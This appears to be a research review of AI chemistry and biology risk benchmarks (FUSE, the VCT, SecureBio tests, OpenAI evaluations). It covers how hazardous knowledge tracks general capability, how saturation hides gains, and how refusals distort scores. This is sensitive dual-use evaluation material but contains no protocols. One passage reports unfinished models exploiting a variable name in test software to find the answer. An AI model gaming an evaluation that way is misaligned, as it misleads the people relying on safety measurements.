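Much newer results come from *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing how far a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. One part measures knowledge, and the others measure how well a model resists harmful requests and how usable its answers are when it complies. Jin and colleagues ran it on twelve commercial models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi families, released from March 2023 to August 2026.

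The knowledge part has 3,773 questions with four options each, 1,938 in biology and 1,835 in chemistry. They come from GPQA, a large collection of science questions called SciKnowEval, and Chinese college-entrance exams. Jin and colleagues turned the answers into ability estimates with item response theory, using a formula that allows for guessing:

P(correct) = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

As before, θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. Random guessing gives the right option a quarter of the time, so a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering it correctly, compared with 50% under the simpler formula.

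Newer models generally knew more. In chemistry, the 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 44.0% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.5 answered 79.5% three years later. But most of the questions cover ordinary science. Jin and colleagues sorted them by topic and found only 304 that dealt with a specific hazard. The rank correlation between the models' scores on those 304 questions and their scores on the whole set was 0.93, so models that knew more science in general also tended to do better on the hazard-specific questions.

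That figure shows very little about hazardous biology, because 265 of the 304 questions are about chemistry. The questions are also less dangerous than "hazard-specific" may suggest, since 137 are about chemical safety and 108 are about toxicology, which a careful laboratory manager ought to know. Jin and colleagues picked out 138 questions that come closer to helping with misuse, and their published scores give a rank correlation of about 0.83 between that group and the whole set. Some of the drop is expected, because a score based on 138 questions is noisier than one based on 304.

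FUSE doesn't measure general capability. It compares ordinary science with hazardous science, so it can't show whether a model that is better at law or programming also knows more toxicology.

Individual models can depart considerably from the pattern. Kimi-K3 came second on the whole set with 82.2%, but scored only 67.4% on the 138 most relevant questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 79.6% on the whole set and 78.3% on the 138. It answered 15 more of those questions correctly than Kimi-K3 did, about twice the difference expected from chance. Models with similar scores in general science can apparently differ in how much of the more sensitive material they know.

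### Do biology and chemistry rank the models in the same order?

If one general ability explained performance in every subject, a model's rank in biology should be close to its rank in chemistry. We can check this by hand with the FUSE ability estimates. In the table, d is the difference between a model's biology and chemistry ranks.

| Model | Released | Biology rank | Chemistry rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
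| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi-K3 | July 2026 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | August 2026 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 | 9 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 9 | 2 | 49 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
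| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 86, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 86) / (12 × 143) = 0.70, which is well below most of the correlations above. But the four Claude models account for 75 of the 86, and Claude Opus 4.8 alone accounts for 49. Without the Claude models, the remaining eight rank in the same order in both subjects except that GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3 swap places, and ρ rises to 0.98. Dropping only Opus 4.8 gives 0.86.

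Removing the models that don't fit will always raise a correlation, so 0.98 is not a better estimate of the true value than 0.70. With twelve models, the data are compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. Removing the Claude models does show that the disagreement comes from that one family, which raises the question of why Claude differs.

### Why Claude differs

Claude's biology score rose from 78.2% for Opus 4 to 84.7% for Opus 4.5, then fell to 78.4% for Opus 4.8. Its chemistry score fell from 75.7% to 71.2%, then rose to 78.6%. Jin and colleagues write that knowledge rose with each release in every model family, except for the fall in Claude's biology score. Their own results contain a second exception, the fall in its chemistry score. Both falls are several times larger than the uncertainty in the estimates, so an unlucky set of questions is not a good explanation.

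Blocked answers might explain why Opus 4.8 scored lower than Opus 4.5 in biology. FUSE counts an empty reply as a wrong answer, and the Opus models often sent empty replies in other parts of the study. They returned nothing in 68% to 79% of turns when an automated attacker pressed them for harmful help over several rounds, and for 13.5% to 19.5% of 200 open-ended technical questions. Jin and colleagues think that a filter removed these replies before they reached the user, so the model may have known the answers. Losing about 120 correct biology answers this way, or one question in sixteen, would be enough to lower Opus 4.8 from Opus 4.5's level to its actual score.

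The published results don't show whether this happened, because Jin and colleagues don't report how many knowledge questions got empty replies. One reason to doubt it is that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which also sent empty replies to the automated attacker (15% and 28% of turns), score at or near the top in both subjects. Another is that a filter that reacts to an escalating conversation may not react to an exam question.

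A filter is an especially poor explanation for the fall in chemistry. It should mostly have blocked questions that looked dangerous, yet scores on the 304 hazard-specific questions, nearly all of them chemistry, hardly changed, at 73.7% for Opus 4, 74.0% for Opus 4.5 and 73.7% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.5 lost its points on ordinary chemistry. It may have written some answers in a format the scoring program couldn't read, which FUSE also counts as wrong, or Anthropic may have changed the mix of subjects in training. Scoring each model only on the questions it answered would separate lost knowledge from blocked replies.

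A model's refusals reflect its knowledge much less closely than its test scores do. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 have almost the same average ability in FUSE, but they score 89.9 and 60.2 out of 100 for resisting harmful requests. Blocked replies account for much of that gap. Among the chat models that Ren and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between general capability and resistance to direct requests for harmful biological and chemical help was only −0.09.

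### Old models and new ones

A bigger problem for the FUSE results is the time between releases, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. The six FUSE models released before 2026 rank in the same order by release date, by score on the whole set and by score on the 304 hazard-specific questions. Any other quantity that rose steadily over those years would also give that order, even if it had nothing to do with science.

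The six models released in 2026 are more informative, and their scores on the whole question set track their scores on the hazard-specific questions much less closely. The rank correlation between the two is 0.49, compared with 1 for the six older models.

The rank correlation of 0.49 among the six newer models doesn't mean that the link has weakened. Their scores on the whole set range only from 78.5% to 84.0%, compared with 55.6% to 78.1% for the older models. On the hazard-specific questions, the newer models are within 5.6 points of one another, and each score has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so chance alone could reorder them. With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so 0.49 is compatible with either no link or quite a strong one.

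Another approach is to keep all twelve models and adjust for release date. A partial correlation estimates how closely two measures x and y would agree if a third measure, z, did not vary:

r(xy, given z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²)).

Here x is the score on the whole set, y is the score on the hazard-specific questions and z is the release date. The correlation between x and y is 0.93, and z correlates at about 0.85 with x and 0.84 with y. The formula gives a partial correlation of roughly 0.75, so a model that does better at general science than others of its age also tends to do better on the hazard-specific questions. This estimate is rough because it comes from only twelve models, and it is slightly inflated because the 304 hazard-specific questions are part of the whole set.

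Whether to adjust for release date depends on what the correlation is used for. Adjusting for age removes a coincidental correlation between children's shoe size and vocabulary. Adjusting for release date also removes some of the effect of general capability on hazardous knowledge, because later models are more capable in general as a result of their developers using more computing power, more data and better training methods. Someone who wants to know whether next year's models will know more hazardous chemistry can use the unadjusted correlation. It is close to useless for a regulator choosing which of this year's models to test first, who needs to know whether general scores distinguish between models of the same age.

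Release date matters less in the study by Ren and colleagues, whose models mostly came out in 2023 and early 2024 and differed mainly in size. The eight Qwen-1.5 models belong to a single generation, yet their capability scores range from −7.56 for the smallest to 2.46 for the largest. Size raises a similar difficulty, however, because a larger model retains more of all its training data. That would raise both scores even if hazardous and useful work needed different skills, so a high correlation across sizes is good evidence that the scores rise together but weaker evidence that the two kinds of work need the same skills.

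### Models of about the same age

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) comes closer to the comparison that isn't possible with FUSE. It tested 18 models on both general and biology benchmarks. All were available by July 2025, and most were less than a year old. Five can run with or without "thinking" (step-by-step reasoning before answering), and the lab tested three of those five both ways, for a total of 21 sets of scores.

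MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, most with ten answer options. BioLP-Bench tests whether a model can find a mistake that has been inserted into an ordinary laboratory procedure and would make the experiment fail. The rank correlation between published scores on the two is 0.71. BioLP-Bench measures troubleshooting rather than hazardous knowledge, so this figure can't be compared directly with the ones for WMDP. Still, models of similar age rank in a broadly similar order on the general exam and the practical biology test.

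There are large exceptions. DeepSeek-V3 came second on MMLU-Pro and fifteenth on BioLP-Bench, while GPT-4o came eighteenth and eleventh. Anyone who used MMLU-Pro to decide which models needed a biology test would have misjudged both. The models also range from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, so size may explain part of the 0.71 correlation, as it may in the work of Ren and colleagues.

Shanghai AI Lab tested three models both with and without thinking before answering. This comparison removes that problem too, because a model's age, size and training data are the same either way. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without thinking and then with it. ProtocolQA, from LAB-Bench, is another test of fixing laboratory procedures.

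| Model | MMLU-Pro | BioLP-Bench | ProtocolQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.7 → 82.3 | 28.0 → 30.3 | 63.0 → 73.2 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 69.3 → 78.0 | 15.4 → 18.9 | 46.3 → 63.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 55.4 → 72.1 | 9.1 → 12.2 | 29.6 → 52.8 |

All nine scores went up. The gains on BioLP-Bench are small enough that any one of them could be due to chance, but those on ProtocolQA are large. Since nothing new had been added to the models, the gains must have come from better use of existing knowledge rather than from learning more biology. This helped with both general exam questions and laboratory problems.

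Part of the gain may come from unequal length limits. Shanghai AI Lab limited the length of answers from models that weren't reasoning but not from those that were, so some of the lower scores could come from answers that were cut off. The comparison also covers only three models and includes no hazardous questions. Running WMDP or the Virology Capabilities Test with thinking on and off, and counting refusals separately, would show whether better reasoning also raises scores on more sensitive material.

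## How have biology and chemistry scores changed from one model generation to the next?

Biology scores have risen quickly since 2022, and the best models now beat specialists on several tests. Models have become much better at answering expert questions about laboratory work, but have improved far less at predicting how biological molecules behave. Much less evidence exists for chemistry.

*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) covers the early years most broadly. Justen ran 27 models from major developers, released between November 2022 and April 2025, ten times each on eight biology benchmarks. The most striking change was on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), where the best score rose more than fourfold and, by the end, OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists. Several models also matched or beat experts on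 the biology questions in GPQA and WMDP, and on a LAB-Bench task about DNA cloning.

A model that already answers more than a quarter of the VCT's questions correctly can't quadruple its score, so later gains were bound to be smaller when expressed as multiples of the previous score, however fast the models were improving.

### Virology troubleshooting from 2024 to 2026

The VCT has the best record of scores across model generations because SecureBio has kept giving it to new models. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who wrote it, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. All the techniques they cover are standard in legitimate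 research.

Each question comes with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Flipping a coin for each statement would give a 1 in 16 chance of getting a four-statement question right and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten statements. The experts' average of 22.1% is therefore much better than guessing, though still low for people who answered only questions in their own specialities. SecureBio attributes the low average to the answers being a consensus among several virologists, which individual specialists often miss. A model is trained on the work of hundreds of virologists, which may help it match that consensus.

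The scores below come from SecureBio's tests and from TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks VCT results.

| Model | Released | VCT score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 31 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | February 2025 | 28 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 37 |
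| Gemini 2.5 Pro | July 2025 | 37.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 53.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 57.8 |

Between o3 and GPT-6 Astra, the best score in the table rose by 14 points in just under 17 months, or about ten points a year. Gemini 1.5 Pro had passed the median expert well before o3, in February 2024. That was months before developers released the first models that reason step by step before answering, so models first passed the median expert without this kind of reasoning, though it may have widened their lead since.

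Newer models usually score higher, with some clear exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out five months after o3 and scored nearly four points lower, and GPT-4.5 scored lower than the older o1. The rank correlation between release date and score, calculated from the table, is about 0.90 for all thirteen models and 0.78 for the ten released before 2026. The higher figure overstates the trend because all three models from 2026 set a new record when SecureBio tested them, and successive records always rise. Scores also rise with release date across all four models released in the last twelve months, but there is a 1 in 24 chance of that happening if the order were random.

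Scores from different reports are harder to combine. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers sometimes report the same benchmark, such as the VCT, differently. OpenAI uses a set of 350 questions from SecureBio and got 55.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, two points more than SecureBio did. OpenAI's reported human average for this set has fallen from 40% to 22.1% since 2025, probably because the scoring became stricter. LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test* lists 61.0% for xAI's Grok-4.1 Thinking, which would put it ahead of Astra, but it is the only model on that page, so the score can't be checked against others obtained in the same way.

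### Three flagship models on four tests

SecureBio has three more knowledge tests, which it keeps private. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work on pathogens that an expert panel considered especially concerning for misuse. World-Class Bio has 96 questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, and models must write their own answers. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026 and later did the same for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

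| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.0 | 53.5 | 57.8 |
| Molecular biology | 56.2 | 60.0 | – |
| Human pathogens | 64.7 | 66.5 | 65.9 |
| World-Class Bio | 53.2 | 67.6 | 61.6 |

The virology score rose both times, the human pathogen score barely changed, and the World-Class Bio score rose sharply, then fell by nearly half of that gain. World-Class Bio scores had been erratic before. GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower than both GPT-5.2 (56.2%) and GPT-5.4 (57.2%).

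Some of this movement comes from the way the tests work. SecureBio tested an unfinished version of GPT-5.5 in April, and the July report on GPT-5.6 gives GPT-5.5 a higher World-Class Bio score of 59.7%. Using that score would cut the gain from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol from about 14 points to about nine. SecureBio's published margin of error for GPT-5.5, 0.6 points, covers only differences between repeated runs on the same questions. The test has only 96 questions, and a different set of 96 similar questions would typically move a score by about five points by chance alone. Astra's lower score is therefore weak evidence that it knows less of this material than GPT-5.6 Sol, although the comparison is somewhat more reliable than the five-point figure suggests because both models answered the same questions.

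The way refusals are scored matters even more. SecureBio usually leaves refused questions out of the score, which works well when a model refuses few of them. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the human pathogen test and scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the rest, but the questions it answered may have been unusually easy. On a 60-question OpenAI test of hands-on biology knowledge, GPT-5.4 scored 65% with refusals counted as wrong and 83.8% with refusals counted as right. The gap implies that it refused or only partly answered about 19% of the questions, and leaving those out gives a score of about 80%. A researcher who mixed these methods could find a large rise or fall between generations where none had happened.

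Models have also improved on longer tasks. In ReproBAIT, an agent must rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. On six of these tasks, Astra reached 83% of the original tools' performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's report on Astra. Astra was also the first model SecureBio tested that produced workable protein designs within the limits on time and computing power.

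SecureBio's biologists also talked to the models at length and found weaknesses that quizzes tend to miss. Three biologists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours with GPT-5.5. It proposed a series of experiments that largely matched an unpublished study, but it misread some papers and kept defending its false conclusions until someone pointed out the mistake. Its biological reasoning was strong on programming tasks, but it sometimes made basic errors, such as indenting a Python script incorrectly. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a model that gave experts meaningful help but still needed human input because its judgement and perspective were limited. OpenAI's summary of the same assessment also lists poor communication and weak decisions about risk among the model's weaknesses.

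### How saturated tests hide growth

A test is saturated when the models that people want to compare all score close to the highest score they can reach. Item response theory (IRT) shows why such a test hides progress. Suppose that a new model is one unit more capable than the old one. If a question's difficulty is halfway between the two models' abilities, the chance of a correct answer rises by 24 points, from 38% to 62%. If its difficulty is three units below the old model's ability, the chance rises by only three points, from 95% to 98%.

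IRT also gives a measure of how much a question tells us about a model's ability. In the one-parameter model, this is

information = P(1 − P),

where P is the model's chance of answering correctly. It is highest, at 0.25, when the model has an even chance. At P = 95% it is about 0.048, so it takes more than five of these easy questions to learn as much as from one well-matched question.

Errors in the answer key can make a test saturate well below 100%. If the key is wrong for 8% of the questions, a biologist who answers every question correctly will score 92%, and so will a model that does the same. Justen found that scores levelled off well below 100% on PubMedQA, which asks questions about medical research papers, and on the biology parts of MMLU and WMDP. Justen suspects that these tests are saturated and that some of their questions contain errors. A flat score on WMDP, the most widely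 used public test of hazardous knowledge, is therefore weak evidence that new models' hazardous knowledge has stopped growing.

*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, used item response theory (IRT) to examine what AI can do now that it could not do before. It found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, but a harder group still separates the models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk.

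Average scores can badly understate recent progress. A hypothetical benchmark might have 80 easy questions, on which every new model scores 98%, and 20 hard ones, on which the score rises from 20% to 50% in one generation. The overall score would rise by only six points, from 82.4% to 88.4%, although the success rate on the hard questions more than doubled. Statistics can't show whether the hard questions matter most, because that is a judgement about how an attack might work.

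Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that all the publicly described benchmarks for biological risk have saturated rapidly, including some designed to capture practical laboratory skills. SecureBio found that on ABC-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview programmed the laboratory robot perfectly on every run, and Claude Opus 4.6 designed DNA pieces perfectly on every run, so those two tasks can't measure any further improvement in these models.

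Comparisons with human experts also stop distinguishing between models once the models outscore all the experts. In 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists who answered the same VCT questions. A year later, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on the test, so a ranking against them can't show that Astra is better still. The answer key may also become unreliable, because SecureBio has found several cases where models consistently give answers that differ from it. Once models surpass the experts who wrote the key, some answers marked wrong may be correct.

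Saturation can also be too easy an explanation for a score that doesn't rise. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0% on TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI's test of fixing errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, which was below GPT-5.5's score. OpenAI suggests that the test may be saturated and the difference just noise. The test has only 156 questions, so noise is plausible. But a model that gets about half of them wrong probably hasn't saturated the test, unless many questions have faulty answers or can't be solved from the written description.

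### A single index for biology

SecureBio now publishes its scores on a dashboard, "Trends in Biology", which covers more than three years, nine developers and over a dozen measures. SecureBio runs every model through the same process, which avoids many of the problems with combining scores from different reports. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a member of SecureBio's AI team showed an early version of the dashboard, in which the best models' scores were rising on every biology test plotted.

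The dashboard includes a Bio Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Saturation is less of a problem for an index like this than for a single test, because an easy test can distinguish between the models of 2023, a hard one can distinguish between those of 2026, and models tested on both make it possible to place all the models on one scale.

The Bio Capabilities Index and the ECI can be compared to test whether biology capability rises with general capability. Their scales are arbitrary, so only their rankings of the models are easy to compare. Over three years of fast progress, those rankings would largely agree just because newer models tend to score higher on both. Comparing models released within the same few months is more useful because it reduces the effect of release date.

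A single biology score also hides differences within biology. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the virology score rose by about four points while the World-Class Bio score fell by six. An index combining the two might barely change.

### Hard tasks where newer models barely improved

OpenAI has a separate set of tests for much more advanced biological capabilities, such as designing new biological molecules. Several use unpublished laboratory results, so a model can't have memorised the answers. The table gives OpenAI's scores for two successive flagship models and the warning level it set after consulting outside experts.

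| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how mutations change a protein's function | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Ranking interactions between viruses and host cells | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Picking out the protein that binds to a target | 7.6% | 0.0% | 30% |
| Designing DNA that regulatory proteins bind to | 13.7% | 11.3% | 90% |

Only the first score rose. A version of Astra without refusal training scored 0.35 on the same task and 0.45 on the virus task. The two versions therefore differ by up to 0.05 on each task, so the gain in the first row may be smaller than it looks. Scores also changed little one generation earlier, between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.528 and 0.529 on a test of predicting how well variants of a gene-therapy carrier package their contents.

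Astra did improve in other fields. On a test of working out what a computer program does without seeing its source code, it solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These two models are the clearest case of one technical ability improving sharply while scores on some dual-use biology tasks barely changed.

The last two rows of the table should carry less weight, and OpenAI has retired both tests. In the binding test, a model saw five similar proteins and had to find the one that worked, without being told that there was only one. Some unfinished models inferred this from a variable name in the testing software. In the DNA test, a second AI model predicted whether the tested model's design or one from a free, specialised program would bind better. A higher score could therefore mean that the tested model had learned to exploit errors in these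 predictions. Still, the specialised program beat OpenAI's flagship model nearly nine times out of ten.

One explanation is that general progress helps most with biology tasks that use skills models also practise in other fields. Rebuilding a published tool means reading a paper and writing code, and Astra improved considerably at that. Predicting an unpublished measurement requires knowing how particular molecules behave, and much of that knowledge may not exist in any text. The prediction tasks could also be so hard that real improvements don't show up in the scores yet. Results from a few more generations of models should make it easier to tell these explanations apart.

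Scores on ordinary troubleshooting are also mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5% on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, where it has to explain how to fix a flawed procedure. That is close to the 42% median for scientists with PhDs and well below the 54% needed to place in the top fifth of them. The same model scored far above the specialists on virology troubleshooting.

The difference could come from the format, since the virology questions list statements to choose from, while ProtocolQA requires written answers. But TroubleshootingBench also requires written answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0% on it, well above the 36.4% threshold for the top fifth of experts. Both comparisons rely on small groups, with 19 scientists for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench, so whether a model beats experts depends a good deal on which experts took each test.

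A new model can also fail to improve at everyday data analysis. LatchBio's *scBench Updates* tested models on data from single-cell experiments, which measure gene activity in individual cells. Gemini 3.1 doubled its predecessor's accuracy and Claude Opus 4.7 improved modestly, but GPT-5.5 was much faster than its predecessor without being significantly more accurate. LatchBio sells software for this kind of work, so it has a commercial interest in the subject but no obvious reason to favour any one developer's model.

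### The thinner record for chemistry

Chemistry has no test like the VCT, which gives the same expert-level biology laboratory problems to one generation of models after another. In the GPT-5.6 card, for example, OpenAI assesses biological and chemical risk as one category, but all seven of the tests it lists are about biology. OpenAI prioritizes biology because biological threats are potentially more severe, and it uses those results to assess the whole category. SecureBio's four knowledge tests and Justen's eight benchmarks are also about biology.

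The longest chemistry series is in FUSE, where scores rose from 44.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 to 79.5% for GPT-5.5 in 2026. Random guessing would score 25%, so a fairer scale counts guessing as 0% and a perfect score as 100%. On that scale, scores rose from 25% to 73%, though mostly on ordinary exam questions.

It is much less certain whether models have improved as quickly at planning a chemical process or working out why a reaction failed. In biology, GPT-5.6 Sol beat every specialist who took SecureBio's virology test but remained near the median on ProtocolQA. Performance on chemistry exams and in the chemistry laboratory could easily differ as much.

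### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones in biology. In April 2026, SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with other leading models, both open-weight and closed, and GPT-5.5 scored highest on the VCT, at 52.0%.

The FUSE rankings give a rough estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In biology, Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, ranked between Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and GPT-5.4 (March 2026), so closed models in the sample passed its level four to eight months earlier. In chemistry, it ranked between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 (April 2026), a delay of three to four months. The true delays could be longer, because the sample contains only twelve models and a closed model outside it may have reached the same level earlier.

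Exam scores may understate how far open-weight models trail the leading models in practical work. In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 ranked far higher on the general exam than at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. This is only one model, but open-weight models that trail by a few months on FUSE's exam questions could trail by longer in troubleshooting.

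## Why do so many different abilities improve together?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others, even when the subjects seem to have little in common. Hazardous biology and chemistry are part of this pattern. If a single underlying ability explains the pattern, a developer who improves a model at anything will also improve it at biology. If developers instead raise each ability separately, they could leave biology out with little loss to the model's other abilities.

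### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs (15, according to its description of the method) and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. On average, a model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on benchmarks in other categories almost as well as on those in the same category.

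These figures depend a good deal on which models took each test. A pair of benchmarks could be included with only five models in common. One of Epoch AI's examples, a test of how long a task a model can complete, covers models from 2019 to 2025, which tends to raise its correlations with other tests. Another covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for its results to disagree with those of other tests.

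*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger sample of 156 models. It looked for hidden factors that would explain the correlations between the models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. Only one factor was larger than those that appear in random data, and it accounted for 75% of the variation in scores.

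That 75% is consistent with Epoch AI's 0.73. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor, and if there is only one factor, two tests should correlate at the product of their loadings. If the factor explains 75% of the variation, a typical loading is about 0.87, so a typical pair of tests should correlate at 0.87 × 0.87, or about 0.75.

The share can be much lower when the tests are more varied. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to benchmarks created since 2023, including tests of watching videos, operating a computer and playing a factory-building game. The first component explained only about half of the variation. GPQA Diamond had the largest weight in it, so expert science ability is closely related to whatever this component measures.

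### Evidence for more than one factor

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models from 2020 to early 2023 on 27 tasks. Scores on the tasks had an average correlation of 0.56. They found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next word in a text). These factors were also positively correlated with each other, at 0.22 to 0.51.

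The language-modelling factor shows how much the results depend on the choice of models and tests. Some of the 29 models had been through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. These models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50). Nearly all commercial models now have this training, and comparisons between them seldom include raw text prediction, so the factor would disappear from most current data even if the models worked in the same way. The sample was also small, and the three-factor model fitted it rather poorly.

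Epoch AI's analysis of newer models found a second component that was barely large enough to distinguish from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at office tasks and operating a computer, but weak at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI thinks this reflects Anthropic's decision to concentrate on coding and other agentic work. None of the seven benchmarks with the largest weights on this component tests biology, so it is only indirect evidence about whether biology ability could vary separately from other abilities.

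*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 4,000 open models on a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. It compared several possible factor structures by how well each predicted answers left out of the fitting. A single general factor predicted them well, and adding a separate factor for each benchmark improved the predictions. Six unrelated factors with no general one predicted the answers equally well but fitted the correlations between benchmarks worse. If the structure with both general and specific factors applies to a biology test, part of the score reflects general capability and part is specific to that test. A developer might be able to change the specific part alone.

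### What Krakauer means by the fall of the general factor

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) argues that the general factor has explained a smaller share of the variation since 2024, although models kept improving on the factor itself.

Krakauer divided models into four periods and applied principal component analysis to each, using four tests: MMLU, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

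| Period | Models | Share captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer argues that all abilities used to rise together because developers all made similar models larger and trained them on more text. Later they began to specialise in step-by-step reasoning, tool use or code, and their models' strengths diverged.

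The 64% is weak evidence because it comes from four models. Krakauer shuffled the scores at random to see how large a first component could appear by chance. With seven models and four tests, one shuffle in twenty gave a share of at least 64%, and this would happen more often with four models. Krakauer accepts that the result for this last period is only suggestive. No analysis with enough data to test showed a second factor that stood out from chance.

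The fall between the middle two periods has better support, and it also appears when GPQA Diamond is added as a fifth test (from 92% to 77%). Krakauer says the fall can't be a side effect of newer models being better at everything, because the models within a period are only months apart. But the earlier period lasted about a year and the later one six months, and a longer period allows more general improvement, which raises every correlation. By 2024, models were also scoring near the top of several of the tests, where small differences are mostly noise.

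The correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro is too imprecise to support Krakauer's reading that writing code and answering hard knowledge questions are nearly independent. Only nine models had scores on all six tests in that comparison, so the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

Krakauer also reports that once the general factor is removed, the remaining scores tend to be negatively correlated. Arithmetic alone would produce most of this, so it is weak evidence that models lose coding ability as they gain knowledge. Removing the general factor is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average, so a model that is above its average on one test has to be below it on another. For k tests with equal leftover variation, the average correlation must be −1/(k − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer found.

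Release dates explain part of the general factor but far from all of it, because some models are better than others of the same age at nearly everything. Across 19 models and five tests, the first component captured 90% of the variation. After Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each test, the first component still captured 77%, and all ten pairs of tests remained positively correlated.

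### The "deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce a general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and developers must work on each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers have the money to build them.

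AI has looked narrow at some times and general at others. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent explanation. It cites the Claude dimension and, more importantly, the large sums developers spend on training data for particular industries, which would be unnecessary if general progress were enough to improve every skill. It considers neither point decisive, since developers could be buying this data and also getting a good deal of transfer between subjects.

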